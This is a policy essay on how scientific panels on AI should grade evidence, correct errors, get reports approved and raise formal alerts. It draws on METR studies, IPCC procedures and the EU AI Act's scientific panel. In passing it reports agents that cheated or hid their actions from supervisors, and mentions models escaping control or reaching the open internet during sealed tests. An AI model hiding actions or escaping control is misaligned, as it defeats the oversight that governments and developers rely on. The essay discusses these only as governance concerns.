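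A claim that circulated in early 2026, that AI tools cut experienced developers' working time by 18 per cent, shows how this would work for AI. Suppose an official wants to cite it. In 2025 METR had found that experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). In February 2026 METR (2026) published raw results from a follow-up study. Ten of the original developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Among 47 new developers the saving was 4 per cent, and that interval also included zero.

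| Step | Reason | Certainty after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | METR assigned each task at random to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed" | High |
| Bias: down two levels | Some developers refused to work without AI, and 30 to 50% held back tasks they did not want to do without it | Low |
| Imprecision: down one level | Ten developers, and an interval that includes no effect | Very low |
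| Indirect evidence | The developers used tools from late 2025, on their own open-source projects | Very low, the bottom of the scale |

METR reached much the same conclusion, calling its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. It was more confident about the direction, because the developers and tasks missing from the study were probably those that gained most from AI, so the true saving was probably larger than the measured one. Interviews with participants also suggested that AI now helped more than it had in early 2025. A careful brief would therefore rate two claims separately: AI tools probably help these developers more than they did a year earlier (low certainty), and they save about 18 per cent of working time (very low certainty).

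Two people could rate six main findings this way in a day or two. Most other evidence on AI capabilities would be harder to rate because GRADE has no agreed starting level for a benchmark score, but the reasons for lowering a rating still apply. METR's time horizons have historically had error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks. A claim about general office work based on the software horizon would lose at least one level for indirect evidence.

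Labels often get lost when other people repeat a finding. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts that presented the follow-up as showing an 18 per cent productivity boost. The posts also got the arithmetic slightly wrong, since someone who needs 18 per cent less time for each task can do 22 per cent more tasks in the same time. A panel can make the label harder to drop by putting it in the same sentence as the number, but people can still quote only part of the sentence.

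### Observation, interpretation and projection

Readers need to know which statements are findings and which are forecasts. In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen next. Bengio and colleagues cover current capabilities in one section and capabilities by 2030 in another, which gives four scenarios ranging from stagnation to faster progress. An editor can sort the statements in a ten-page draft in an afternoon and catch forecasts worded as findings.

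An interpretation is harder to notice when it is part of a description. Tucker and colleagues object to the brief's statement that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" to benefit the group. The logs can show what the agents wrote and did, but "willingly" adds a claim about motive. The panel had explained that words such as "cheat" and "try" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind, but Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel did not keep to this.

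They have a point about the wording, but their own claim that the system "did exactly what it was built to do" is as much an interpretation as the panel's. An agent that hides its actions is harder to supervise whether or not it has intentions, so officials need to know about the hiding. A brief could quote the log, then give an interpretation in a separate sentence with its own confidence label.

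### Recorded dissent

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. But its preliminary report records only the members' broad agreement, so a reader can't tell which points some members rejected or how many objected.

The panel could email all 40 members to ask whether they agree with each of the six main findings, and let anyone who disagrees explain why in one sentence. This would reveal findings that sound more settled than they are. It would take about two days, but might save time overall because the writers would not have to find wording that hides a disagreement.

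The drawback of reporting disagreement is that it makes news. When the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, the interim version of Bengio's report, came out in May 2024, the trade publication Computer Weekly headlined its story *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. Industries have also used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did for decades. Publishing how many members agree helps with both problems, because "37 of 40 members agree" is much harder to exploit than "experts disagree". Some members may still keep quiet if they expect their government or employer to find out how they answered.

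### Outside review and declared interests

A short outside review works best when the panel asks the person most likely to know if a claim is wrong. An email to Bloom would probably have stopped the Erdős claim within a day. For a ten-page brief, three specialists could each spend two or three days checking the numbers, looking for missing evidence and testing whether the conclusions follow.

Reviewers could not repeat an experiment in a short review, and they might miss a mistake in the analysis. But longer reviews miss mistakes too. METR corrected an error in its time-horizon calculations in March 2026, three months after the refereed version of its paper came out, so the error had apparently survived peer review.

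Review can also continue after publication if the authors share their data, as METR does. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that METR's original paper gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50 per cent time horizon of 59 minutes, although the model had succeeded on almost 60 per cent of tasks that take people one to two hours. The model had failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled the fitted curve down. An official would have found this breakdown by task length useful, even though the paper's statistics were not necessarily wrong.

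Declaring conflicts of interest takes each author perhaps half an hour. Authors should make a new declaration for every brief, because a member who works for an AI company may have no stake in a brief about schools but a large one in a brief about that company's agents. Readers can use a declaration to see where bias is likely, but it doesn't remove the bias. Structural opacity is one of Tucker and colleagues' four main complaints about the UN panel, so a declaration that only the secretariat sees would not satisfy everyone.

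Sometimes a panel can check how much a possible bias could change its results. About 15 per cent of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Anthropic told METR that it had not. METR could not verify this, but it recalculated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 without the public tasks, and the figure fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspected that the figure fell because the model was good at the kind of task removed, not because it had been trained on those tasks. METR (2026) published both figures, so readers could see how much the estimate depended on Anthropic's claim.

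### Versions, corrections and four revised claims

Readers need to know a report's cut-off date for evidence as well as its publication date. Bengio and colleagues state that their February 2026 edition uses evidence from before December 2025. That edition came out five days after METR raised its estimate for GPT-5 by more than half, and anyone who checked the cut-off would have known to look for newer figures. Adding both dates and a list of changes takes minutes, but someone has to stay responsible for the document after the team has moved on.

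Several well-known claims about AI have since changed.

| Claim | First figure | Later figure | Change | How readers were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's 50% time horizon | 138 minutes (August 2025) | 214 minutes (29 January 2026) | Up 55% | METR published old and new figures side by side |
| Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon | About 14.5 hours (20 February 2026) | Just under 12 hours (3 March 2026) | Down 17% | METR added a dated entry to its results page, then a detailed note on 20 March |
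| Effect of AI tools on the time experienced developers need | 19% longer (2025) | 18% shorter (24 February 2026) | 37 percentage points, with the direction reversed | METR published a post explaining why the new figure was unreliable |
| Open Erdős problems that GPT-5 had solved | 10 (October 2025) | None (the same month) | The whole claim | Bloom replied in public, and Weil's post disappeared |

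Readers need to know why these figures changed, because the reasons differ. GPT-5's horizon rose mainly because METR changed its set of tasks. The developer figure probably changed partly because the tools improved, so the 2025 result may have been correct at the time.

The change to Opus 4.6's estimate corrected a mistake in METR's software, which had included a penalty that made every fitted success curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches 50 per cent success at a longer task length, so the penalty made them look more capable than the data justified.

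Readers who had noted METR's confidence intervals would not have been badly misled. Aigazine gave the original interval for Opus 4.6 as six to nearly 98 hours, which easily includes the corrected figure. GPT-5's new estimate was inside its old interval too. One version of GPT-4 was an exception in the January revision. According to METR, its horizon fell by 57 per cent, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below the old interval's lower limit of 4.0.

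METR disclosed the mistake openly, but not in a way that was very convenient for readers. On its results page, METR wrote only that it had corrected "a regularization mistake that affected our measurements", without giving the size of the change. It published a detailed explanation 17 days later and also mentioned the correction in its February progress report (METR, 2026). None of this automatically reached people who had read "14.5 hours" on a news site. A panel that keeps a list of the governments and journalists who received the first version can at least send them the corrected one.

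Weil's post about the Erdős problems is now deleted, according to Futurism's *Do the Math*. Deletion stops a false claim from spreading further, but someone who returned to the post would find no explanation. A panel should leave the old text in place with the correction above it.

### The dispute over early and late errors

Critics of fast reporting worry that writers in a hurry will repeat what companies say about themselves. Tucker and colleagues argue that frontier developers make their models look powerful by presenting failures of testing and oversight as startling model behaviour. They say the UN panel adopted that framing and so set a dangerous precedent for scientific advice to governments. The critics also worry that an official who acts on a false alarm may ignore the next report, and that a panel publishing only a few texts a year has few chances to regain trust.

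Those who favour speed reply that delay can also lead to errors, because officials keep making decisions with the old report, which may be less accurate than a hasty new one. They would rather publish an honestly labelled finding than nothing. When the UN panel's preliminary report came out in July, António Guterres told governments "do not wait", as UN News (2026) reports. He was talking about shared rules for AI, but governments that follow his advice will need provisional evidence to write them.

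METR's record gives some support for reporting quickly. If horizons double every 4.3 months, the 55 per cent revision to GPT-5's horizon equals less than three months of progress, and the mistake over Opus 4.6 equals little more than one month. A yearly report with a three-month lag is typically nine months behind. Anyone who waited for a settled figure would have been further from the truth than someone who used METR's first estimate.

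The correction does not seem to have hurt METR's credibility either, since the UN panel quoted its doubling times four months later. But the mistake was modest, and METR found and announced it itself. A government-backed panel that raised a false alarm about a biological weapon would probably not recover so easily.

Which side is right depends on the decision. Let *p* be the probability that a provisional finding is true, *W* the cost of acting on it if it is wrong, and *D* the cost of delay if it is right. If waiting would settle the question, acting early has the lower expected cost when

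*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

The losses below are invented and in arbitrary units. They are for a finding that a new model may have a dangerous ability. The last column adds five units to *W* for the trust the panel would lose by being wrong.

| Decision | How far it can be reversed | Early and wrong (*W*) | Late and right (*D*) | Act early if *p* is above | The same, with lost trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
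| Order extra tests | Fully, within days | 1 | 20 | 5% | 23% |
| Hold a release for two weeks | Mostly | 5 | 20 | 20% | 33% |
| Pass a law that would take years to repeal | Hardly at all | 50 | 10 | 83% | 85% |

On these figures, those who favour speed are right about the extra tests, even if the finding is probably false. But their critics are right about the law, because a mistake would last for years and a few months' delay would do less harm. Accounting for lost trust hardly affects the decision about the law, but it makes the threshold for ordering tests more than four times as high. Clear labels and visible corrections therefore matter most for small, reversible decisions, where they can limit the loss of trust.

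Waiting for a careful study doesn't always settle the question, though, because officials may be asking about the model's successor by the time the study is ready. Delay may therefore do more harm than it seems to.

The risks of acting early also change when the finding is reassuring. If a brief reports that a model can't help novices build a weapon, a government may relax a safeguard in response. That could do great harm if the finding is wrong, while keeping the safeguard for another month usually does little. A panel can reasonably publish a warning labelled "low certainty", but it should wait for much stronger evidence before telling a government that a model is safe.

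## Who must approve a report

A panel can do all of these checks itself, but it may then have to wait for sign-off, the approval a report needs from its authors, reviewers or governments before publication. Sign-off can take much longer than fact-checking, but it gives a report authority, because a government that has approved a text cannot easily disown it.

The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, has the best-known system of government approval. Its 195 member governments decide what each report will cover, scientists write it, and the governments approve its summary. Most designs for an AI panel borrow from this system or try to avoid its delays.

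### How the IPCC approves a report

Three working groups of scientists cover the physical climate, the effects of warming, and ways to limit it. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), their reports go through six stages:

1. Experts meet to draft an outline. Governments then decide whether they want the report, and agree its scope, timetable and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The elected leaders of each working group choose among them, aiming for a balance of expertise, region, gender and earlier IPCC experience.
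3. The authors write a first draft, and experts have at least six weeks, and normally eight, to comment.
4. The authors write a second draft, and governments and experts have at least eight weeks to comment.
5. The authors write a final draft, and governments send written comments on its summary for policymakers.
6. Government delegates meet to approve the summary line by line. They accept the full report without discussing each line.

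Governments that accept the full report agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced (IPCC, 2024). After that, the authors may change the chapters only to match the approved summary, apart from minor editing. Diplomats cannot freely rewrite the science, because authors attend the meeting and judge whether each proposed change fits the chapters, according to *The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter on these sessions.

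The comment periods take far longer than the approval meeting. Delegates usually approve a summary of about 30 pages in roughly five days, so at that pace they could approve a ten-page brief on AI in less than two days. If the last round of comments also lasts eight weeks, the usual minimum for government reviews, the three rounds take at least 22 weeks, or about five months. METR's time horizon would more than double in that time.

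A full cycle of IPCC reports usually takes five to seven years (*Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body*, 2026). The sixth took eight, from 2015 to 2023 (Carbon Brief, 2023). Its last part, a synthesis that delegates approved in March 2023, used no research published after 11 October 2021 (Carbon Brief, *IPCC wraps up its most in-depth assessment of climate change*). A report on AI agents with the same 17-month lag would understate their time horizon about 16-fold on the day it came out.

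Special reports are quicker because each covers a single issue. The sixth cycle had three, on 1.5°C of warming (2018), land (2019), and the ocean and frozen regions (2019). Governments requested the 1.5°C report through the UN climate convention and approved it in October 2018, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). That was less than three years after the Paris Agreement. Few scientists had studied the 1.5°C goal before then, so the request also encouraged new research. But in almost three years, METR's time horizon doubles about eight times.

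The IPCC has a faster procedure for its Technical Papers. Experts and governments get at least four weeks to comment on a draft, and governments get at least four more to comment on the revised version. The authors then consult the IPCC's elected bureau and finish the text. The bureau can add a footnote if a government still objects. Governments never formally approve the paper, and it must carry a notice saying so. But the authors may use only material from earlier IPCC reports, so a Technical Paper on AI could restate old findings quickly but could not report new ones.

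### What approval is worth, and what it costs

*Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026) reports that all governments recognise the IPCC's findings as a factual basis once they have adopted them. The summary has a "perceived binding force" in UN climate talks, according to research cited in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025). IPCC findings helped persuade governments to aim for 1.5°C in the Paris Agreement, and international courts have cited them.

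No AI report has this standing. The US government could decline to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report without contradicting anything it had approved. But approving a report doesn't stop a government from later leaving the body that produced it. American delegates took part in approving the 2023 climate synthesis, and the United States quit the IPCC in January 2026.

Approval can also weaken the wording. Major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, softened the 2023 summary during a week of line-by-line edits, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. Authors can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters, but sentences may still become vaguer or disappear. Bommasani adds that authors seeking consensus tend to focus on quantified expected outcomes, which can leave out extreme possibilities.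 That would be a serious problem for AI, since experts disagree most about its extreme risks.

Getting 195 governments to agree is hard even when most have no complaint. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a given sentence, independently of the others. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.99^195, or 86 per cent. Governments often object in blocs, so the true figure would be lower, but 30 pages would still draw many objections.

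Approval gives a say to countries that supply few authors. In the fifth and sixth assessments, 14 countries provided 60 per cent of the authors who drafted the summaries. *The Politics of Approval* describes the final session as the place where developing countries challenge how scientists from richer countries have framed the subject. But developing countries often have fewer resources for this. In one IPCC survey, 6 of 19 developing and transition countries (32 per cent) had not carried out a government review of any of the reports in question, compared with 12.5 per cent of developed countries.

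Governments can also cause delay long before there is a text to approve. For the seventh assessment, the scientists in charge proposed finishing all three working-group reports by September 2028, in time for UN climate talks that November. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and others want two of them finished in 2029. Robert Vautard, one of the scientists, says governments typically settle a timetable in "a matter of minutes". By October 2026 they had failed to agree on one six times in a row, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) reports that on 4 December they agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed the timetable decision again, to a meeting in March.

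### Four designs for AI

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose proposal led to the UN's AI panel, wanted scientists to publish without government approval. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended that 30 to 50 experts reach their findings independently and publish an annual report, quarterly digests, and ad hoc reports on emerging issues. Publishing this way would be quick, but the quarterly digests were to cover ways AI could help meet the UN's development goals, in fields such as health and education. News of a dangerous capability would have to wait for the annual report unless the panel thought it merited an ad hoc report.

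In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) preferred to split the work between two bodies. The paper grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, ran with Oxford University. In their plan, governments and scientists would write a broad UN report together over several years, much as they do at the IPCC. Outside the UN, independent scientists would report at least once a year on the risks of the most advanced AI.

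They found no ideal host for the scientists' report. The national AI safety institutes represented few countries. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had a strong record of publishing yearly technical reports but would probably not include China as an equal partner. The International Science Council had wider membership but less reliable funding.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposes a single UN panel designed to report quickly and still get its reports approved. Four working groups would each report every six months and could write ad hoc reports in between. A group would publish a preliminary draft as soon as its own members approved it, then issue a final version after consulting a central committee of experts. Trager was also a core contributor to the Carnegie–Oxford paper.

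That committee would also write an annual report for a council of 40 governments to approve. If the council could not reach consensus, it could approve the report by a two-thirds vote. Changing the committee's text would also take a two-thirds vote, but any government on the council could add a footnote of dissent.

The annual report would need approval from two-thirds of the 40 governments, or 27, so no single government could block it, though 14 together could. The same 27 governments could also rewrite a finding against the experts' wishes. Governments can't do that at the IPCC, where the authors have a veto. The Oxford design would be safer if its experts had a veto too.

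Bommasani proposed that researchers build a consensus through the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The International AI Safety Report already gathers and weighs evidence, but Bommasani argued that nobody had the job of working out what AI scientists agree on. NeurIPS could try a year-round working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after the conference. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, so a survey could show how widely researchers share a view. But governments would have no part in approving the results and could ignore them.

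The table compares these designs with the IPCC and the panel that the UN set up. The lags are estimates, based mostly on how long similar reports have taken.

| Design | How often | Authors | Who approves | Likely lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Every 5 to 7 years, plus special reports | Hundreds of scientists | 195 governments, line by line for summaries | Over a year for a synthesis |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | Yearly, quarterly and ad hoc | 30 to 50 experts | The experts | Weeks to three months |
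| Pouget and colleagues: UN report | Every few years | Scientists and governments together | Governments | A year or more |
| Pouget and colleagues: separate report | At least yearly | Independent scientists | The scientists | One to three months |
| Morse and colleagues: working groups | Every six months and ad hoc | 15 to 20 experts in each group | The group, for a preliminary draft | Weeks |
| Morse and colleagues: main report | Yearly | 15 to 20 experts | 40 governments, by two-thirds if necessary | Three to six months |
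| Bommasani | Yearly, at the conference | AI researchers | The researchers | Several months |
| UN panel as set up | Yearly, plus briefs | 40 experts | The experts, by broad agreement | About a month |

### What the UN chose

The UN adopted a design close to the Advisory Body's, but without the quarterly digests. The panel's experts publish without government approval, so it resembles UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, more than the IPCC.

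Pouget and colleagues thought UNSCEAR's model would work less well for AI. Radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions, whereas AI changes quickly and affects every economy. The panel's record suggests rapid change is a good reason to keep sign-off light. Their point about economics looks stronger, since critics of the panel's July report objected to its passages on investment.

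The UN General Assembly passes resolutions acknowledging UNSCEAR's reports, though governments do not approve the text. It could do the same for the AI panel's annual report after publication, which could give the panel some authority without delaying the report. A resolution would commit governments to less than IPCC approval does, but it would make the report harder to ignore.

Scientists now lead two international assessments, including the International AI Safety Report, but nobody produces the slow, government-approved report that Pouget and colleagues wanted from the UN.

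### Whether one body can do everything

Pouget and colleagues claimed that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks. Governments are more likely to accept a report they helped write, but involving more of them takes longer. Some countries care most about extreme risks and others about missing out on the economic benefits, and a report that covers everything may lose focus. A strict peer-review rule would make the report more rigorous but leave out the newest evidence, much of which companies keep private.

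The UN panel is the best counterexample so far, because governments created it by consensus and it has published quickly. But governments have accepted the panel as a source without accepting its findings as fact.

The IPCC's example weakens the claim in a different way. The claim is convincing for a single text, but much less so for an institution, which can publish texts with different levels of government review. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries, accept its chapters, and only comment on its Technical Papers. An AI panel could likewise publish briefs within weeks on its own authority and once a year ask governments to approve a short list of findings that still seemed correct.

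But keeping both kinds of report in one institution is risky, because a dispute over the slow one can delay the fast one. The IPCC's governments spent months of 2026 disputing the budget and the timetable, and work on all the planned reports depended on that budget. Pouget and colleagues wanted separate bodies partly to avoid this problem. Shared advisers and a written agreement would keep the two in touch.

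But separate bodies can confuse readers. Bommasani warns that parallel attempts to form a consensus may fragment it, and the UN panel and Bengio's team have already given different figures for the same FrontierMath record. Pouget and colleagues conceded that a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable option if only one process were possible.

Governments could avoid much of the trade-off by approving methods instead of results, because a definition of "loss of control" could last for years, while a test score may be out of date in months. Morse and colleagues wanted one working group to agree on a definition of risk and possible thresholds for judging it. Bommasani suggested that researchers first seek consensus on which tests are good enough to use in policy.

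Once governments had approved such a method, experts could publish each new result without further approval. A government that disliked a result would have to explain why it no longer trusted a method it had approved. Experts would still have to bring the method back for approval whenever models became too capable for the tests to measure.

### Who may sit on the panel

The choice of authors matters more when governments don't approve the text. Morse and colleagues would exclude anyone who works for a government or a company, or earns significant consulting fees from one, from their central committee. Former employees could serve. Each working group could include up to three people with industry ties, because companies know the most about their own models.

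The UN panel instead lets such people join if they disclose their interests. Joëlle Barral, the Google DeepMind executive on the panel, could not have joined the Oxford committee. Barral's membership gives the panel useful knowledge, but it also gives Barral a say in findings about Google DeepMind and its competitors. A seat on a working group would provide most of the same knowledge with less influence over the final report.

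Industry ties would be harder to manage at NeurIPS. Many people from companies attend, some help lead the conference, and it relies heavily on industry funding. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS could handle these ties much as it handles conflicts of interest in paper reviews. But those rules mainly deal with personal connections between reviewers and authors, so they would do little about an interest that most companies share, such as keeping the threshold for regulation high.

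Pouget and colleagues suggested another way to get company data. Trusted intermediaries, such as the national safety institutes, would collect confidential results and pass them on in combined or anonymous form. A panel could then use the data without giving the company a seat, though the panel would have to trust the intermediary's summary.

A panel also needs members from enough countries for governments to take it seriously. The Advisory Body counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Officials in those countries have less reason to trust an assessment written entirely by scientists from the countries that build frontier models, and it may leave out the problems they face.

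At the IPCC, both sides of the timetable dispute say they are defending inclusion. Kenya called a slower timetable a "great equaliser", because scientists in poorer countries have fewer resources for research and for unpaid IPCC work. Vanuatu argued that delay would leave countries without information before important talks. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) quotes Lindsey Fielder-Cook, an observer from the Quaker UN Office, who took the fairness concerns seriously. But she noted that small island states and many of the poorest countries had not complained about the time for reviews, though they had even less capacity.

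Drawing authors from many countries seems to slow a report much less than needing every government's consent. The UN panel draws members from every region and still finished its first report in four months. A larger group would probably have taken longer, because coordinating many people takes time even when they agree. The IPCC, for example, appointed 664 authors from more than 100 countries for its seventh assessment (IPCC, 2026).

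At the October meeting, Zambia suggested that the IPCC could keep the 2028 date and still include developing countries if it avoided overlapping reviews and gave those countries more support. Support would matter even more on a fast AI panel, where members can't ask for an extra year. The Advisory Body wanted experts to serve as volunteers, which favours people whose employers can spare them. If the UN paid for members' time and for research assistants, scientists from poorer countries could do more of the work without delaying publication.

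## Alerts that call for an official response

For a formal alert, the law names an office that must receive it and decide by a deadline whether to act. By contrast, a government can approve a report and then do nothing about it. No official had to reply, for example, when the UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in. The clearest example of a formal alert for AI is in the EU, where a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission's AI Office a *qualified alert*, a warning about a general-purpose AI model.

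### Who sits on the EU panel

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission appoints up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. Each EU country, as well as Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, gets one to three seats if it has suitable applicants, and nationals of these countries must fill at least four-fifths of the panel. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

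Zenner (2025) writes in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that member states had pushed for the national quotas. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, doubted that small countries such as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the work. He wanted people who had tested advanced models independently of the companies that make them.

The European Commission appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026. Judging by the nationalities it listed, 49 come from the quota countries, one more than the minimum, so the Commission filled all but one of the seats open to other nationalities. Two of those seats went to Yoshua Bengio and to Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety group FAR AI.

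The ban covers only ties to AI providers. The panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, is chief executive of The Future Society, according to El Cronista. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the organisation joined an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the AI Act fully. This is a much weaker conflict of interest than a job at OpenAI, and members' declarations of interest are public, but a company that was the subject of an alert would probably bring it up.

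### From suspicion to decision

According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground is useful for a model trained with less than 10^25 operations that is as capable as larger ones. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Commission could then designate the model as having systemic risk, and its provider would have to assess risks and report serious incidents.

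The panel can't use an alert for every important finding. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before would be hard to present as an alert, because it concerned a company's pace rather than the risk from a particular model. An alert about an unreleased model might also be challenged, because the Act's research exemption is in dispute.

An alert must give a contact at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. Any member can start preparing one, but a simple majority of all members must approve it, which is 31 votes on a full panel. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no. If 20 members were absent, 31 of the other 40 (78 per cent) would have to agree. The panel may also vote by "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless members object by a deadline, and this could save days.

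The rules on pay may discourage members from starting an alert. The European Commission pays them for tasks that the AI Office requests, so a member who drafts an alert on their own initiative is apparently not paid for it.

The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to take measures. If it decides not to, it must close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks begin only when the alert is complete. Before taking a measure, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent.

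The European Commission's *Recital 163* describes alerts as something that will "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but under Article 90 the Commission only "may" use its powers. So the AI Office must decide whether to act on an alert, but it is free to decide against acting. It must give reasons for refusing the panel's request for company documents, but the regulation does not require reasons for closing an alert. Adding that requirement would take little effort and would make an alert much harder to dismiss.

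Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had powers to follow up on alerts. It can demand information, and the European Commission's *Article 92* explains that it can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before asking a provider to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must have an evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern.

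A decision would come 28 days after a panel member sees a worrying test result if drafting and voting take a week each and the AI Office uses its full two weeks. An evaluation would add at least one or two weeks, judging by how long METR needs for a single model, so the Commission would have its own evidence after at least five or six weeks. The US government held GPT-5.6 back for 13 days, so an EU alert on the first day of such a hold would not have led to a decision before the model came out.

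### No alert so far

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission expected to rely on alerts to monitor AI models from August 2025 until its full powers began a year later. But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert for the first ten of those 12 months.

The panel does not seem to have issued any alert by early December 2026. On 25 November, the Commission described the panel's work without mentioning one, and in December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic. An unpublished alert is still possible, because the regulation does not expressly require the Commission to announce alerts.

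The panel has had some influence without issuing an alert. On 9 October it held a special meeting about models escaping control, models becoming harder to monitor, and AI that improves itself. Its members then suggested questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. In its November questions, the Office also asked what the companies had changed since the break-ins.

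An alert would have added little in this case because the AI Office already knew about the break-ins and was asking questions. Alerts should matter more when the Office has missed something or is reluctant to act. Outsiders sometimes find problems first. El Cronista reports that speakers at a New York conference in September said independent researchers, not the companies, had discovered security breaches in Australia's public healthcare system.

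### Alarms in public health and nuclear power

Other fields have had formal alert systems for decades. The International Health Regulations require nearly every country to warn the World Health Organization (WHO) of dangerous outbreaks. In the United States, nuclear power plant operators must warn nearby authorities and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of emergencies.

| | EU qualified alert | International Health Regulations | US nuclear plants |
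|---|---|---|---|
| Who raises it | A majority of the scientific panel | The country where the event occurs | The plant operator |
| Trigger | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the systemic-risk conditions | "Yes" to two of four questions, such as whether the event is serious or unusual; a few diseases always count | A reading or event that reaches a level fixed in advance |
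| Time limit for the warning | None | 24 hours after the country has assessed the event | 15 minutes to declare an emergency, then 15 more to notify state and local authorities; the NRC within an hour of the declaration |
| Who receives it | AI Office | WHO | State and local authorities, and the NRC |
| What follows | A decision within two weeks on whether to take measures | WHO's director-general may call an emergency committee, then decides whether to declare an international emergency | Steps that an emergency plan already sets out |

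Nuclear operators can act within minutes because engineers have already decided which readings matter. Jackson and colleagues point out that this approach assumes people can list most of the ways a system may fail, which does not hold for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. An AI panel will usually have to argue about what a result means before it can raise an alarm. But a few AI events are simpler. If an agent reaches the open internet during a sealed test, the developer could treat this like a radiation reading at a nuclear plant and tell a named official within the hour.

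The health rules are a closer model for uncertain evidence. WHO can ask a country to verify a rumour from the press, and the country has 24 hours to give a first reply or at least acknowledge the request. The EU panel has no comparable power, and its process for requesting company documents is far too slow for checking a rumour about an AI model. A third of the panel's members must authorise a request, the AI Office then has two weeks to consider it, and the company receives questions only after that.

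### The 22-country declaration

On 21 September 2026, the day the UN panel published its brief, 22 countries adopted a declaration on the sidelines of the General Assembly. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister led the effort. The declaration says AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control" and points towards an independent supervisory body, according to dpa-AFX. António Guterres welcomed the declaration and noted its call for UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

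Such an institution would go further than the EU's alerts because crossing a threshold would trigger a meeting of governments. But the 22 countries, about a ninth of the UN's membership, called only for exploring the idea. Canada has also proposed a new body, an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter that The Future Society joined asks the EU to support it.

Governments had already taken up the idea of thresholds at the Seoul summit in 2024, where 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on severe AI risks and 16 developers made safety commitments. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to arms control, where treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright. A weapons ban can rest on a definition, but a capability threshold is harder to apply because someone has to measure how capable a model is, and that measurement will have some error.

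### What a threshold needs

Suppose governments want to meet before any AI model reaches an 80 per cent success rate on hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours. They would need to agree on four things.

An agreement on which alerts call for an official response would have to specify, among other things, what to measure. AISI's cyber time horizon is a candidate, but the agreement would also have to fix how many tokens a model may use, because the same model does better with a larger budget. The AI Act's computing threshold is easy to measure but only loosely related to ability.

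Governments also need a tester with early access and no stake in the result. The open letter criticizes the AI Act for basing its most demanding duties on what providers declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission can appoint members of its scientific panel to evaluate models. That would bring in scarce expertise, but a member who had voted for an alert would be checking their own suspicion, so it would be better to appoint one who had not worked on the alert.

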